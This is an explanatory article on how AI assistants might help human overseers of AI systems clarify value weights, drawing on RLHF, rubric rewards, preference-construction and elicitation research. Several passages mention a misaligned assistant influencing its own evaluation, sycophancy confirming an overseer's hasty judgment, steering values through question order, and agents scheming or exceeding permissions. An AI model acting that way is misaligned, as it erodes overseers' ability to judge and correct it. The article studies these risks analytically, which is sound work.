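# AI assistance with value clarification and moral reflection for human overseers

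## What must an overseer decide, and why might they want an AI's help?

AI-assisted value clarification is the use of an AI system, usually a conversational one, to help a person state, examine and make consistent what matters to them in a choice. Overseers, the people whose judgments a developer or institution uses to evaluate, train or approve an AI system, particularly need this help. They must say how much one good outcome counts against another (a more capable system against a safer one, for example), and many of them cannot. An assistant might help by asking them questions, showing them what each option would lead to, or setting out the arguments. It might also push them towards an answer that they would not have reached on their own and would not want.

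### Who oversees AI systems

Some overseers rate the outputs of AI systems during training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labelers, who ranked between four and nine of a language model's outputs for each prompt from best to worst. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and used them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. They then trained the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A labeler's opinion of a few outputs therefore shapes many others that no labeler reads.

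Other overseers watch a system while it runs and step in when it fails. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that these overseers are typically experts in the field or specialists trained to spot AI failures, and that the European AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk applications. They draw on four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (not exhausted or drunk) and want to do the work properly. A doctor could meet all four conditions and still not know how much extra waiting time to accept for a small cut in misdiagnoses.

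Some overseers decide whether a company may train or release a system at all. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that capability against unauthorized behavior, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. At Anthropic, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the company's risk report when a decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Marginal risk is roughly the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers' systems already pose. More people may become involved in these decisions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive,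 Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". His proposal would let regulators block internal training as well as commercial releases, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### Facts and weights

An approver deciding whether to release a system has to make factual sub-judgments and set value weights. Factual sub-judgments concern what is or will be the case, such as how often the system exceeds its permissions and how much work it does in a day. Value weights are numbers that represent how much one outcome counts against another in the overall judgment. Better testing can improve the factual sub-judgments, but the approver still has to decide how many hours of saved work would make up for one breach of permissions.

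In simple cases, people can tell factual claims from value judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations between chatbots and their users, illustrates its rule for doing this with two examples. "You're burned out" is a factual claim about the user, while "You deserve better treatment" is a judgment about what is right.

For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI told labelers that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness on most tasks. But they were to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes domain such as medical or legal advice. OpenAI left them to use their best judgment about what counted as "much." Ouyang and colleagues also report that the same labelers had put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. A labeler could therefore have ranked the same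 output differently on the two occasions, even if their view of the facts about it had not changed.

More recent training methods use explicit weights. They score an answer with a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In the standard form, described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the reward is the sum of the answer's scores on the criteria, each multiplied by a weight. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers can therefore earn the same reward even if they pass and fail quite different criteria.

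The people in charge of such training do not always choose the weights. In the experiments on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt and marked each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In *Focal Reward* (2026), GPT-4o weighted the criteria once for each training example, before training began, with weights that sum to one. So an AI can do at least this part of the work without an overseer, instead of helping one do it.

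*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that people would lose something by letting an AI choose their research topics, even if it could predict their values perfectly. On this view, a community settles what it cares about by deliberating, so even a correct choice by an AI would bypass the process that gives the choice its authority. The paper supports AI tools that aggregate preferences and propose agendas, provided that people make the decisions. Its argument assumes that values are not fixed facts to be discovered. Someone who thinks each overseer already gives definite weights to different values, which a good enough model could infer, will find the argument less convincing, but may still want a person to be accountable for the decision.

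Facts and weights are also harder to separate than the definitions suggest. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observe that when researchers ask people whether an outcome is "better or worse", the answers mix factual and value-laden parts, and that nobody can cleanly separate the two when building a model. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* lists the usual grounds for a related objection in the philosophy of science, including that choosing one research problem over another is already a value judgment. So is choosing which safety tests to run. Deciding that the tests are sufficient also involves values, since an evaluator who fears releasing a dangerous system will want more evidence before calling it safe than one who fears delay.

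Even the factual sub-judgments can be matters of opinion. Anthropic determined in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross one of the company's capability thresholds, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant a certain experiment is to whether the next AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Experts may well disagree, and splitting the question into smaller ones may leave some that are just as vague. The paper still defends splitting, as long as people find each piece easier to judge than the whole. The same defence works for separating facts from judgments about how much they matter, since even an imperfect separation can show two people that they agree about a system's behavior and differ over what matters.

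### Two systems and one weight

Suppose that an approver can release only one of two systems. Testers have scored both out of 100. System A scores 90 on usefulness and 60 on safety; system B scores 70 and 85. Let w be the weight on usefulness, between 0 and 1, so that the weight on safety is 1 − w. The totals are:

A: 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

B: 70w + 85(1 − w) = 85 − 15w

A and B score equally when 45w = 25, or w ≈ 0.56. A scores higher when w is above that and B when it is below. At w = 0.60, A leads by 78 to 76; at w = 0.50, B leads by 77.5 to 75. The approver only needs to know which side of 0.56 their weight falls on, not its exact value. But feeling that usefulness and safety matter "about equally" doesn't settle the choice, because that could mean a weight on either side.

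The choice still depends on the facts. If the testers overrated A's safety by five points and the true score is 55, an approver would prefer A only with a weight above 0.60. An approver with a weight of 0.58 would therefore have picked A using the wrong score but would pick B using the correct one.

A weight also has meaning only in relation to the scales. Suppose the testers stretch the safety scale so that the old 50 becomes 0 and 100 stays the same. A's safety score is now 20 and B's is 70. Neither system has changed, but A now wins only if the weight on usefulness is above 0.71. An approver who still uses 0.60 now gets B, by 70 to 62. "Usefulness is 60% of what I care about" is therefore incomplete until the speaker knows what a point on each scale stands for.

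Adding up the scores is itself a value judgment, because it lets enough usefulness make up for any lack of safety. An approver who will not release anything with a safety score below 65 rejects A whatever w is. OpenAI's instructions to its labelers included a somewhat similar rule, that the exception for much more helpful outputs did not apply in high-stakes domains.

The approver has another reason not to rush to the question of w. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that a tradeoff between two measured properties, such as a model's accuracy and its fairness or interpretability, is not automatically a tradeoff between the values those properties stand for. The practical effect of a score depends on how people use the system. If A's lower safety score means that staff must re-check everything it does, B may be more useful in that office as well as safer. Fazelpour also warns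 against assuming in advance that a model which meets an extra requirement must be noticeably less accurate, since many models can perform about equally well and differ in other respects. The approver therefore has reason to ask whether the developer could build a system C, with A's usefulness and B's safety, before deciding which to give up.

### Why the weights become hard to state

The number of pairwise tradeoffs among n outcomes is n(n − 1)/2, so 5 outcomes involve 10 tradeoffs. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* have 7 to 20 criteria, so a person comparing every pair in one rubric would face between 21 and 190.

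In principle, an overseer comparing 20 outcomes doesn't have to make all 190 pairwise comparisons. If safety counts twice as much as speed, and speed twice as much as cost, then safety counts four times as much as cost. In this way, 19 well-chosen comparisons determine the other 171, but only if the overseer is perfectly consistent. If the same overseer, asked directly, says safety counts three times as much as cost, they have to notice the conflict before they can change one of the three answers. The most modest reason for wanting a machine's help is that a computer can easily keep track of 190 ratios, which is tedious for a person.

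Many of the outcomes are also unfamiliar. Hardly anyone has had to weigh an AI agent's persistence against the chance that it will exceed its instructions. Irving and Askell say people answer questions about values badly because of bias, snap judgment, ignorance of the field, or problems too large to think through in the time available. They add that the right answer may depend on the community it concerns. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, list inconsistency among training data labelers as one of the limits of human feedback, and say such difficulties become more pressing when the task is hard to evaluate.

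Overseers also have little time. Faas and colleagues ran a workshop exercise in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a sample solution to compare with, which an overseer of new systems usually lacks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that supervision does not scale easily when an agent acts faster than its reviewer or works outside the reviewer's expertise. An overseer in that position has little attention left for deciding what matters.

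### Three kinds of help, and where they come from

In an elicitation dialogue, a model asks a person questions to learn their preferences or values. A consequence simulation shows a person modelled outcomes of an option before they judge it. An argument map is a diagram of claims with the reasons for and against each.

The practice of breaking a judgment into parts and working on each one comes from decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices methodically. In *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge: Separating Truth from Justice*, Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argued that social policy often makes poor use of scientific information because people overlook the available methods for coping with uncertainty in scientific judgments. The idea of moral reflection comes from moral philosophy. A person reconsiders their judgments and principles in light of each other and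 may change either. Philosophers call the end point reflective equilibrium. Irving and Askell describe it as the answer a person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the world's knowledge at hand and unlimited time to think, but they doubt whether the concept is well defined for real people.

AI oversight research made this question urgent. Its central problem is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that may outperform them at most of what a task requires, according to one definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018) left open whether this would work on moral questions with a biased judge. Irving and Askell wanted to start testing this with people as the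 debaters instead of AI systems. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is still no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Clarifying a value and changing it

The difficulty is that the helper may be the same kind of system as the one being overseen, or even the same model. A misaligned assistant, one that pursues something other than what the person it serves would want, could then influence its own evaluation. An honest assistant raises a milder form of the problem if the weights the overseer gives to different criteria are used to train its successor. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria in training methods where the rubric and the model develop together. An overseer who asks the model for advice on the rubric becomes part of such a loop.

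Clarifying a value is different from changing it. Suppose that the approver choosing between systems A and B says only that safety is important. The assistant asks whether they would give up 25 points of safety to gain 20 of usefulness. They would not, so their weight on usefulness is below 0.56 and the choice is B. Here the assistant has clarified a value. Now suppose that the approver starts with a weight of 0.50, and the assistant argues that delay also harms the people a more useful system would have helped. After thinking it over, the approver settles on 0.60. Their value has changed, and the choice is now A.

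The change need not be bad, since moral reflection would be pointless if it never changed anyone's view. Influence of this sort is legitimate, in the sense that matters for overseers, if it works through the person's own reasoning and they would accept it after seeing how it worked. The case is still uncomfortable because a small shift, from 0.50 to 0.57, is enough to change B to A, and an approver might not notice it. How far a chatbot can actually move someone's values is an empirical question.

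An assistant can also do harm when it leaves an overseer's values unchanged. *Who's in Charge?* does not code an AI's response as distorting value judgment if it only validates what the user already believes, which is reasonable for a study of AI shaping people's values. An overseer needs a stricter standard because sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they already think or want to hear, could confirm a hasty 0.60 that the overseer would have lowered after a minute's doubt.

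The distinction is easiest to apply to an overseer who already had a weight before the conversation. But people often form their preferences while answering a question instead of reporting ones they already held, a finding psychologists call preference construction. When an overseer does this, it is much harder to say whether the assistant's question about 25 points of safety uncovered the answer or helped produce it.

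## Do people have value weights to report, or do they form them when asked?

If the approver choosing between systems A and B already has a weight in mind, the assistant's question about 25 points of safety can uncover it. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this assumption "an article of faith" among people who study values, choices and attitudes. On this view, people have reasonably well-defined opinions about how desirable different events are, and careful questioning can bring these opinions out without altering them. People may not hold them as numbers, or even in words, so an overseer who can't state a weight can still have one.

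The rival view, preference construction, is that people form their preferences when asked. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic calls this one of the main themes to emerge from two decades of research on decisions. Part of the evidence is that ways of asking that should be equivalent lead to systematically different answers. When two ways of asking about values disagree, it is often unclear which one is wrong, or whether the person already had a value to measure.

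### When two ways of asking disagree

In the collection *The Construction of Preference* (2006), Lichtenstein and Slovic introduce the subject with the standard example, which compares how people choose between bets with how they price them. One bet offers a 90% chance of winning $10 and the other a 10% chance of winning $90, so each is worth $9 on average. Many people offered a pair like this choose the likely win but then put a higher price on the long shot, which psychologists call a preference reversal. Experienced gamblers playing for real money in a Las Vegas casino did it too, so low stakes and lack of practice can't be the whole explanation.

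The same thing happens with public goods. *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) discusses surveys that ask people how much they would pay for something with no market price, such as cleaner air. In experiments by Irwin and colleagues, people favored better consumer goods, such as a camera or video recorder, over better air quality when they priced each improvement separately, but favored better air quality when they compared the two directly. Likewise, an approver who scores systems A and B on different days might choose differently from one who sees them side by side.

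Another experiment in the same paper shows that people lacked even a rough dollar figure for the social cost of a death. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a death from each of 34 causes was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another. If people had a dollar figure in mind, the second group's multiples should have been about 100 times as large, but they were almost identical. The first group rated an alcohol-caused death at 0.91 of the standard and the second rated it at 0.89, which implies a social cost of $910,000 in the first group and $8,900 in the second. But the two groups agreed closely on how the causes compared with each other, with a correlation of 0.94.

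Gregory and colleagues conclude that people had reliable views about which deaths were more serious but did not represent this in money. They allow for other explanations, such as that respondents may have paid little attention to the size of the standard. Even so, anyone who had treated the first group's dollar figures as a record of values they already held would have been badly misled.

### General values without exact weights

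These results are compatible with people having values. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, take the intermediate view that people have basic values but must construct specific preferences from them, because nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation. For example, an approver may sincerely believe that safety matters and that delay does some harm, but never have had a reason to decide how much delay a given gain in safety is worth.

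Gregory and colleagues suggest that the gaps are likely to be where people have little experience of making a choice. People buy groceries constantly, so a price represents their preferences fairly well. They have less experience of buying cars and homes, and none of buying an endangered species. Overseers need weights for tradeoffs that hardly anyone has faced, so their situation is closer to valuing an endangered species than to buying groceries.

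The intermediate view also explains effects that look like confusion. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey of Americans in which 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when that question came first, but 73% agreed when interviewers first asked about American journalists reporting from the Soviet Union. On the discovery view, the second order may have reminded people of a belief in fair treatment that they already held. That is plausible, but many of them presumably already distrusted communists too. The order of the questions seems to have affected how much weight people gave each consideration, and the survey doesn't show which answer was the real one. The essay calls the values of such people "underdetermined".

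The dispute is partly verbal, since Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) argue in *Values and preferences* that when people construct preferences depends on what "construct" means. If it only means that preferences vary with context, then people always construct them, because context affects nearly every part of judgment. An overseer needs to know, more narrowly, whether their weight would have fallen on the other side of 0.56 if the assistant had asked differently.

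Researchers who elicit values also start from different assumptions. Burrows and Brown (2017), in *Eliciting Values In Health Services Research*, describe a "continuum of philosophies" about people's ability to form and express values. Researchers at different points on it design different studies and frequently reach different conclusions. A surveyor who believes people already have values to discover will try not to influence their answers, while Gregory and colleagues think a survey designer should work like an architect, openly helping people build a value they can defend. An assistant that takes the architect's role can offer more help to an overseer who is stuck, but it also has more influence over the result. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that people look for cues when they construct a preference, and that the world supplying those cues may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

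### The same question, ten times

A simple way to test whether someone has a settled view is to ask them again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) did this with people recruited online in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In each of ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney and decided which patient in each pair should get the only one available. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

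In the first of two studies, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of children, how much they had drunk before diagnosis and how many serious crimes they had committed. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards and obesity. The researchers analysed only participants who had given at least 300 answers, which left 19 of 30 people in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

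In one of the hard pairs in the second study, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Across all participants, 52.9% of answers went to A.

The researchers measured stability as how often a person's answers to a repeated pair matched their more frequent choice. Stability was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. On the controversial pairs it was between 85% and 90%, so people departed from their usual answer 10 to 15% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10 to 18%). Only five of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

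This measure can make people look more consistent than they would if asked the same question twice. The lowest possible score is 50%, because one of the two patients must get at least half of the answers. If a person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, they will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), which an institution that asks each overseer only once would not detect.

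Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either. The patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, and people's answers were still 99% stable.

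Participants changed their answers more often when the choice was close. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to every feature, then added up the weighted features to score each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's answers to the controversial pairs were (a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability). The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights, so wavering over a pair would itself have pulled the estimated scores for those two patients together. Still, the finding is consistent with the response times and with common sense.

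In the example of systems A and B, an approver with a weight of 0.90 on usefulness puts A ahead by 15.5 points and will probably say so every time. With a weight of 0.57, A is ahead by less than one point. That approver's answer could easily change from one day to the next, and they may be indifferent between the two. Boerstler and colleagues accept that an indifferent person can choose differently on different days and still be following a consistent strategy, but they note that the patients are not indifferent to who gets the kidney.

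It is harder to tell whether people's weights change or only their answers. The researchers trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared its predictions with those of models from the same person's other sessions. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. As a benchmark, the researchers also trained models on the choices of an imaginary participant who always followed a fixed rule, and those models agreed 89% of the time. The researchers take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. That may explain part of the gap, but the imaginary participant never wavered over a close call, and wavering alone would make two models of a real person disagree more, even if the person's weights stayed the same.

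The participants were also mostly Americans with nothing at stake, and the samples were small. Doctors or patients might give steadier answers, or less steady ones if knowing more about kidney disease gives them more considerations to balance.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant with limited time learns the most by asking about close calls. If it already knows that the approver's weight is between 0.50 and 0.60, it learns nothing from a comparison that depends on whether the weight is above 0.90, but it can halve the range with one that depends on whether the weight is above 0.55. In computer science, using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question is called active learning. In the simplest version, each answer halves the remaining range, so five questions narrow a weight from anywhere between 0 and 1 to an interval about 0.03 wide.

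People answer these questions least reliably. Suppose that the approver's weight is usually 0.57, but one day they say they prefer B to A. A program that simply halves the range will rule out weights above 0.56 and use every later question to search the wrong part of the range.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, say that active learning works well if a person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, the program uses the right kind of model for how the person decides, and the answers contain little random noise. They argue from research in moral psychology that moral judgments may violate all three assumptions. They then tested the effects of such violations using simulated agents instead of people. They compared two active learning methods, both more forgiving than simple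 halving, with a program that asked questions at random. Each agent answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers checked how well the resulting model predicted its answers to 1,000 others.

Some agents changed their weights partway through the questioning. With five features to weigh, the better of the two methods, a Bayesian one that tracks its uncertainty, recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 further questions, even when the agent had switched to completely new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because their later questions were based on answers that no longer applied.

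Other agents did not add up weighted features. Some followed if-then rules, and some gave one feature more weight when another was present, as a person might care more about a patient's dependents if the patient is young. The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that moral considerations often interact like this, so no fixed list of weights captures them. The more an agent's reasoning differed from the program's model, the less it helped to choose questions cleverly. An approver who refuses to release any system with a safety score below 65 would cause the same problem. A program that only considers weighted sums will treat each refusal as evidence of a high weight on safety, and will then mispredict the approver's choices between systems that both score 65 or higher.

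The Bayesian method still beat random questions when agents had fixed weights but answered close calls erratically, even at high levels of noise. But active learning had almost no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next. Whether an assistant should rely on actively chosen questions therefore depends on whether people waver in applying their weights or in the weights themselves, which Boerstler and colleagues' data leave partly open. Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that general values are fairly stable but that people apply them inconsistently, which is close to the intermediate view.

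Suggested remedies include ignoring a person's first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones, but these depend on knowing what kind of instability to expect. Repeating a few questions later in the conversation would at least show an assistant how unstable the answers are, though it would make the conversation somewhat less efficient.

### Asking about swings

In swing weighting, a method decision analysts use to ask for weights, a person compares specific improvements instead of saying how important usefulness or safety is in general. The assistant asks the approver to imagine a system with the lower of the two candidates' scores on each measure, 70 for usefulness and 60 for safety. If they could raise only one score to the better candidate's level, would they raise usefulness from 70 to 90 or safety from 60 to 85?

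Suppose that they say the two swings matter equally. Then 20 points of usefulness are worth as much as 25 points of safety:

20w = 25(1 − w), so w = 25/45 ≈ 0.56

This is the weight at which A and B tie. If the usefulness swing matters r times as much as the safety swing, then w = 25r/(20 + 25r). An approver who says it matters 0.8 times as much has a weight of 0.50, and one who says 1.2 times has a weight of 0.60. Asking about swings also shows whether someone who says "about equally" means that one point of each is worth the same (0.50) or that the two swings are worth the same (0.56).

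With only two systems, the swing question repeats the original choice, because raising usefulness produces system A and raising safety produces system B. The question is more useful when there are more options. If a system D scores 80 for usefulness and 75 for safety, it has the highest total whenever w is between 0.50 and 0.60, which means the approver thinks the usefulness swing matters between 0.8 and 1.2 times as much as the safety swing. An approver who knows only that they find it hard to choose between A and B should therefore probably release D.

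Weights obtained in this way apply only to the ranges in the question. Suppose a system E joins the list, with a usefulness score of 70 and a safety score of 10. Nobody would release it, but the safety swing now runs from 10 to 85, three times its previous length. An approver whose values haven't changed should now say that the safety swing matters three times as much as the usefulness swing. If they still call the swings equal, they have unintentionally cut the value of each safety point to a third, and A, which had tied with B, now wins easily. The people who judged the seriousness of deaths made a similar mistake when they gave the same multiples for a standard loss 100 times as large. Gregory and colleagues therefore insist that the analyst choose a range covering every reasonably possible outcome and keep it fixed throughout.

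Their own proposal puts this step inside a longer procedure. To value the damage from a pollutant in Lake Michigan, for example, an analyst would first ask groups of affected people what they care about, such as scenic beauty, genetic diversity and fishing jobs. The analyst ties each concern to something measurable, like the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Experts estimate those numbers, and the affected people say how much each one matters, so they don't have to understand the chemistry to express a value. The analyst checks the answers against each other, adds up the total and then varies the weights to see which ones affect the result.

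Economists have mostly preferred overall judgments, arguing that people can value a whole thing more reliably than its parts. Gregory and colleagues reply that people who make overall judgments of something complicated usually rely on only a few of its features, and on fewer than they say they do. In one study they discuss, residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in the lakes of one small part of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. This is a good reason to distrust overall judgments, but adding up the values of the parts is also risky, because it assumes that the value of one part doesn't depend on the level of another. The analyst must keep checking whether that is true.

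### What could count as success

If an overseer had no weight before being asked, an assistant can't succeed by finding the right one. Gregory and colleagues faced the same problem with environmental values, which have no market price to compare against. They proposed judging the procedure instead, for instance by whether it covers everything that matters to people, excludes what is irrelevant and separates facts from values. An overseer could judge a conversation with an assistant the same way, but the conversation could meet all of those conditions and still leave them with a weight they would reject a week later.

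Stability is the easiest result to check. If the approver gives 0.58 today and 0.40 next week, with no new information, nobody should train a system on either number. But people's answers can also become stable because they are thinking less. One of the simulated agents in Keswani and colleagues' tests saved effort by dropping every feature except the one it had weighted most heavily. A person who did that would give consistent answers while ignoring most of what they care about. Someone whose answers change, on the other hand, may still be thinking the question through.

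Agreement between different methods is a more demanding test. If swing weighting, direct choices between systems and a discussion with a colleague all put the approver's weight above 0.56, the result probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one method. In the environmental surveys, though, estimates from different methods tended to agree only to within about 50%. If the approver's judgment that two swings were equal were no more precise than that, their weight could be anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.65, a range that includes clear preferences for A and clear preferences for B.

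*Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, by Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, describes two forums in which members of the West German public worked through their values for long-term energy policy. The participants' intuitive judgments conflicted substantially with those that the formal method produced. According to Keeney and colleagues, people were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forum, moving towards more moderate options. This suggests, encouragingly, that laypeople can do this work and don't mind it. It doesn't show that the moderate options were better. Participants may have realised that their first reactions were too extreme, or they may have split the difference because that was the easiest way to make the numbers agree.

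Reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, is a more demanding kind of coherence. A person starts with confident judgments about particular cases, looks for principles that would explain them, and revises the principles or the judgments until they fit together. Suppose the approver believes safety should never give way to convenience. The assistant asks about a system that would lose one point of safety and save its users half their working day, and the approver finds they would release it. They could decide that the principle was too strict, or that they misjudged the case because the half day was tempting. The method doesn't determine which to give up. In the wider form of reflective equilibrium, they also consider the arguments for rival moral theories and the relevant facts.

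This view describes what an overseer does when reflecting well, and unlike the discovery view it doesn't need a hidden number. Its weakness is that there may be more than one equilibrium. Two approvers with the same starting judgments could end up at 0.50 and 0.60, each coherent, because they met the difficult cases in a different order. An assistant that chooses the order therefore has some control over where its user ends up, even if everything it says is true. Human analysts have a milder version of this power. Gregory and colleagues suggest that an analyst go back to groups that disagree and explore whether small changes in their weights would be acceptable and bring the totals closer together. People who hadn't settled on an exact weight may well accept such changes.

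Patient decision aids, which help people choose between treatments, often include a values clarification exercise, such as rating how much each benefit and side effect matters. Trials commonly measure decisional conflict, meaning how uncertain and unclear about their values people feel, and whether their choices match the values they stated. But a persuasive AI assistant could reduce an overseer's decisional conflict by talking them into a bad decision. A match between values and choice is reassuring if the person already held those values, but if they formed them during the exercise and chose a few minutes later, the match shows little more than short-term consistency.

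Later endorsement partly answers these objections. After some time, the approver reviews the decision without the assistant, knowing which questions it asked and in what order, and says whether they still stand by the weight. This would catch a weight that came from a passing mood or a leading question. It would be worse at catching a thorough change of values, because the approver would naturally approve of the values they now hold. It therefore helps to record the approver's answers and reasons before the assistant says anything, so that they can later compare those reasons with their new ones and decide which they find better.

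## Can a model find out what someone values by asking questions?

Swing weighting works only after someone has listed the things to be weighed. The approver choosing between systems A and B had scores for usefulness and safety, but an overseer facing a new kind of system may not know what to weigh. A language model can start without a list by asking in ordinary words what the person cares about and following up on the answers. In experiments, a model that has questioned someone for a few minutes can usually predict their later judgments better than one that hasn't. It is harder to tell whether the model discovered those judgments or helped produce them.

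### Letting the model write the questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, proposed a method called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They describe its aim as making this sum as small as possible:

α × cost + β × disagreement

Cost is the person's effort, such as the number of words they type. Disagreement is the average gap between the model's predictions and the person's own judgments. The weights α and β set how much each matters, so in principle a designer must decide how to trade effort against accuracy before building the tool. Li and colleagues avoided this choice by giving every participant five minutes, which holds effort roughly constant, and comparing how closely the predictions matched participants' judgments.

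In a GATE dialogue, GPT-4 receives the conversation so far, a description of the topic, and an instruction to write the most informative next question. The person answers in their own words. Afterwards, GPT-4 reads the whole transcript and a new case, and estimates the probability that the person would say yes to it. The person judges the same case independently. If the model's estimate is 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no.

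The researchers tried three types of question. In the moral experiment, which was about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, they looked like this:

- An edge case, which the model invents for the person to judge. One participant had to consider stealing from a large corporation that wouldn't notice the loss, to feed a family. They replied that feeding their family would probably justify it but getting back at the corporation would not.
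- A yes-or-no question, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread for a starving child.
- An open-ended question, such as how extreme hunger or poverty affects the ethics of the theft.

The participant's answer about the corporation shows that this approach can find values that the methods in the previous section can miss. A program that compares patients on five fixed features can't learn that a person's motive matters unless someone has already made motive one of the features. But when the researchers let people talk to the model without restrictions in early trials, it sometimes repeated itself or lost track of the task.

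The main experiments had 388 participants. Besides the bread question, they covered which online articles a person would want to read and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. Between 19 and 31 people used each method on each topic. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences, and GPT-4 based its predictions on that paragraph. On the article task, two more groups labeled example articles instead.

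The results depended on the topic. For articles, GATE's questions did significantly better than labeling examples, and open-ended questions did particularly well. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse when it was given people's own paragraphs about their preferences than when it had no information about them. This may have been chance, but some people also misdescribed their preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu".

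On the moral question, the model predicted people's judgments significantly better after a GATE dialogue than with no information about them, but Li and colleagues did not show a significant advantage over paragraphs people wrote themselves. Yes-or-no questions did somewhat better than the paragraphs, but with only about 30 people in each group, this could have been luck. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest advantage, so it doesn't show that the methods are equally good. In the published version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) say only that GATE "matches" existing methods here. An overseer who can write clearly about their values may get as much from writing on their own for five minutes.

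Questions still have advantages. Participants generally found answering them, especially yes-or-no ones, less mentally demanding than writing. People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. Their average coverage rating fell from 5.4 out of 7 before they saw the test cases to 4.8 afterwards on the moral topic, and from 5.3 to 3.9 on articles. Someone who has left out an important consideration is unlikely to notice until they see a case where it matters.

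### Did the questions change the answers?

Participants also reported that the model raised issues they hadn't thought of, more so for morality and email addresses than for articles. Li and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it is also a way for a model to influence someone without arguing for anything. To check for such influence, they compared the proportion of people who said yes to each test case between those who had talked to the model and those who had written paragraphs. The proportions were similar, and the researchers concluded that they saw no such effect.

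This kind of check can rule out only large effects. Suppose half of the 30 people who wrote about the bread question would accept a particular theft. By a standard calculation, comparing them with one GATE group of 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if GATE's questions raised acceptance to about 83%. Pooling all 91 people who answered GATE's questions on this topic lowers that threshold to about 78%, which is still a very large change from five minutes of questions.

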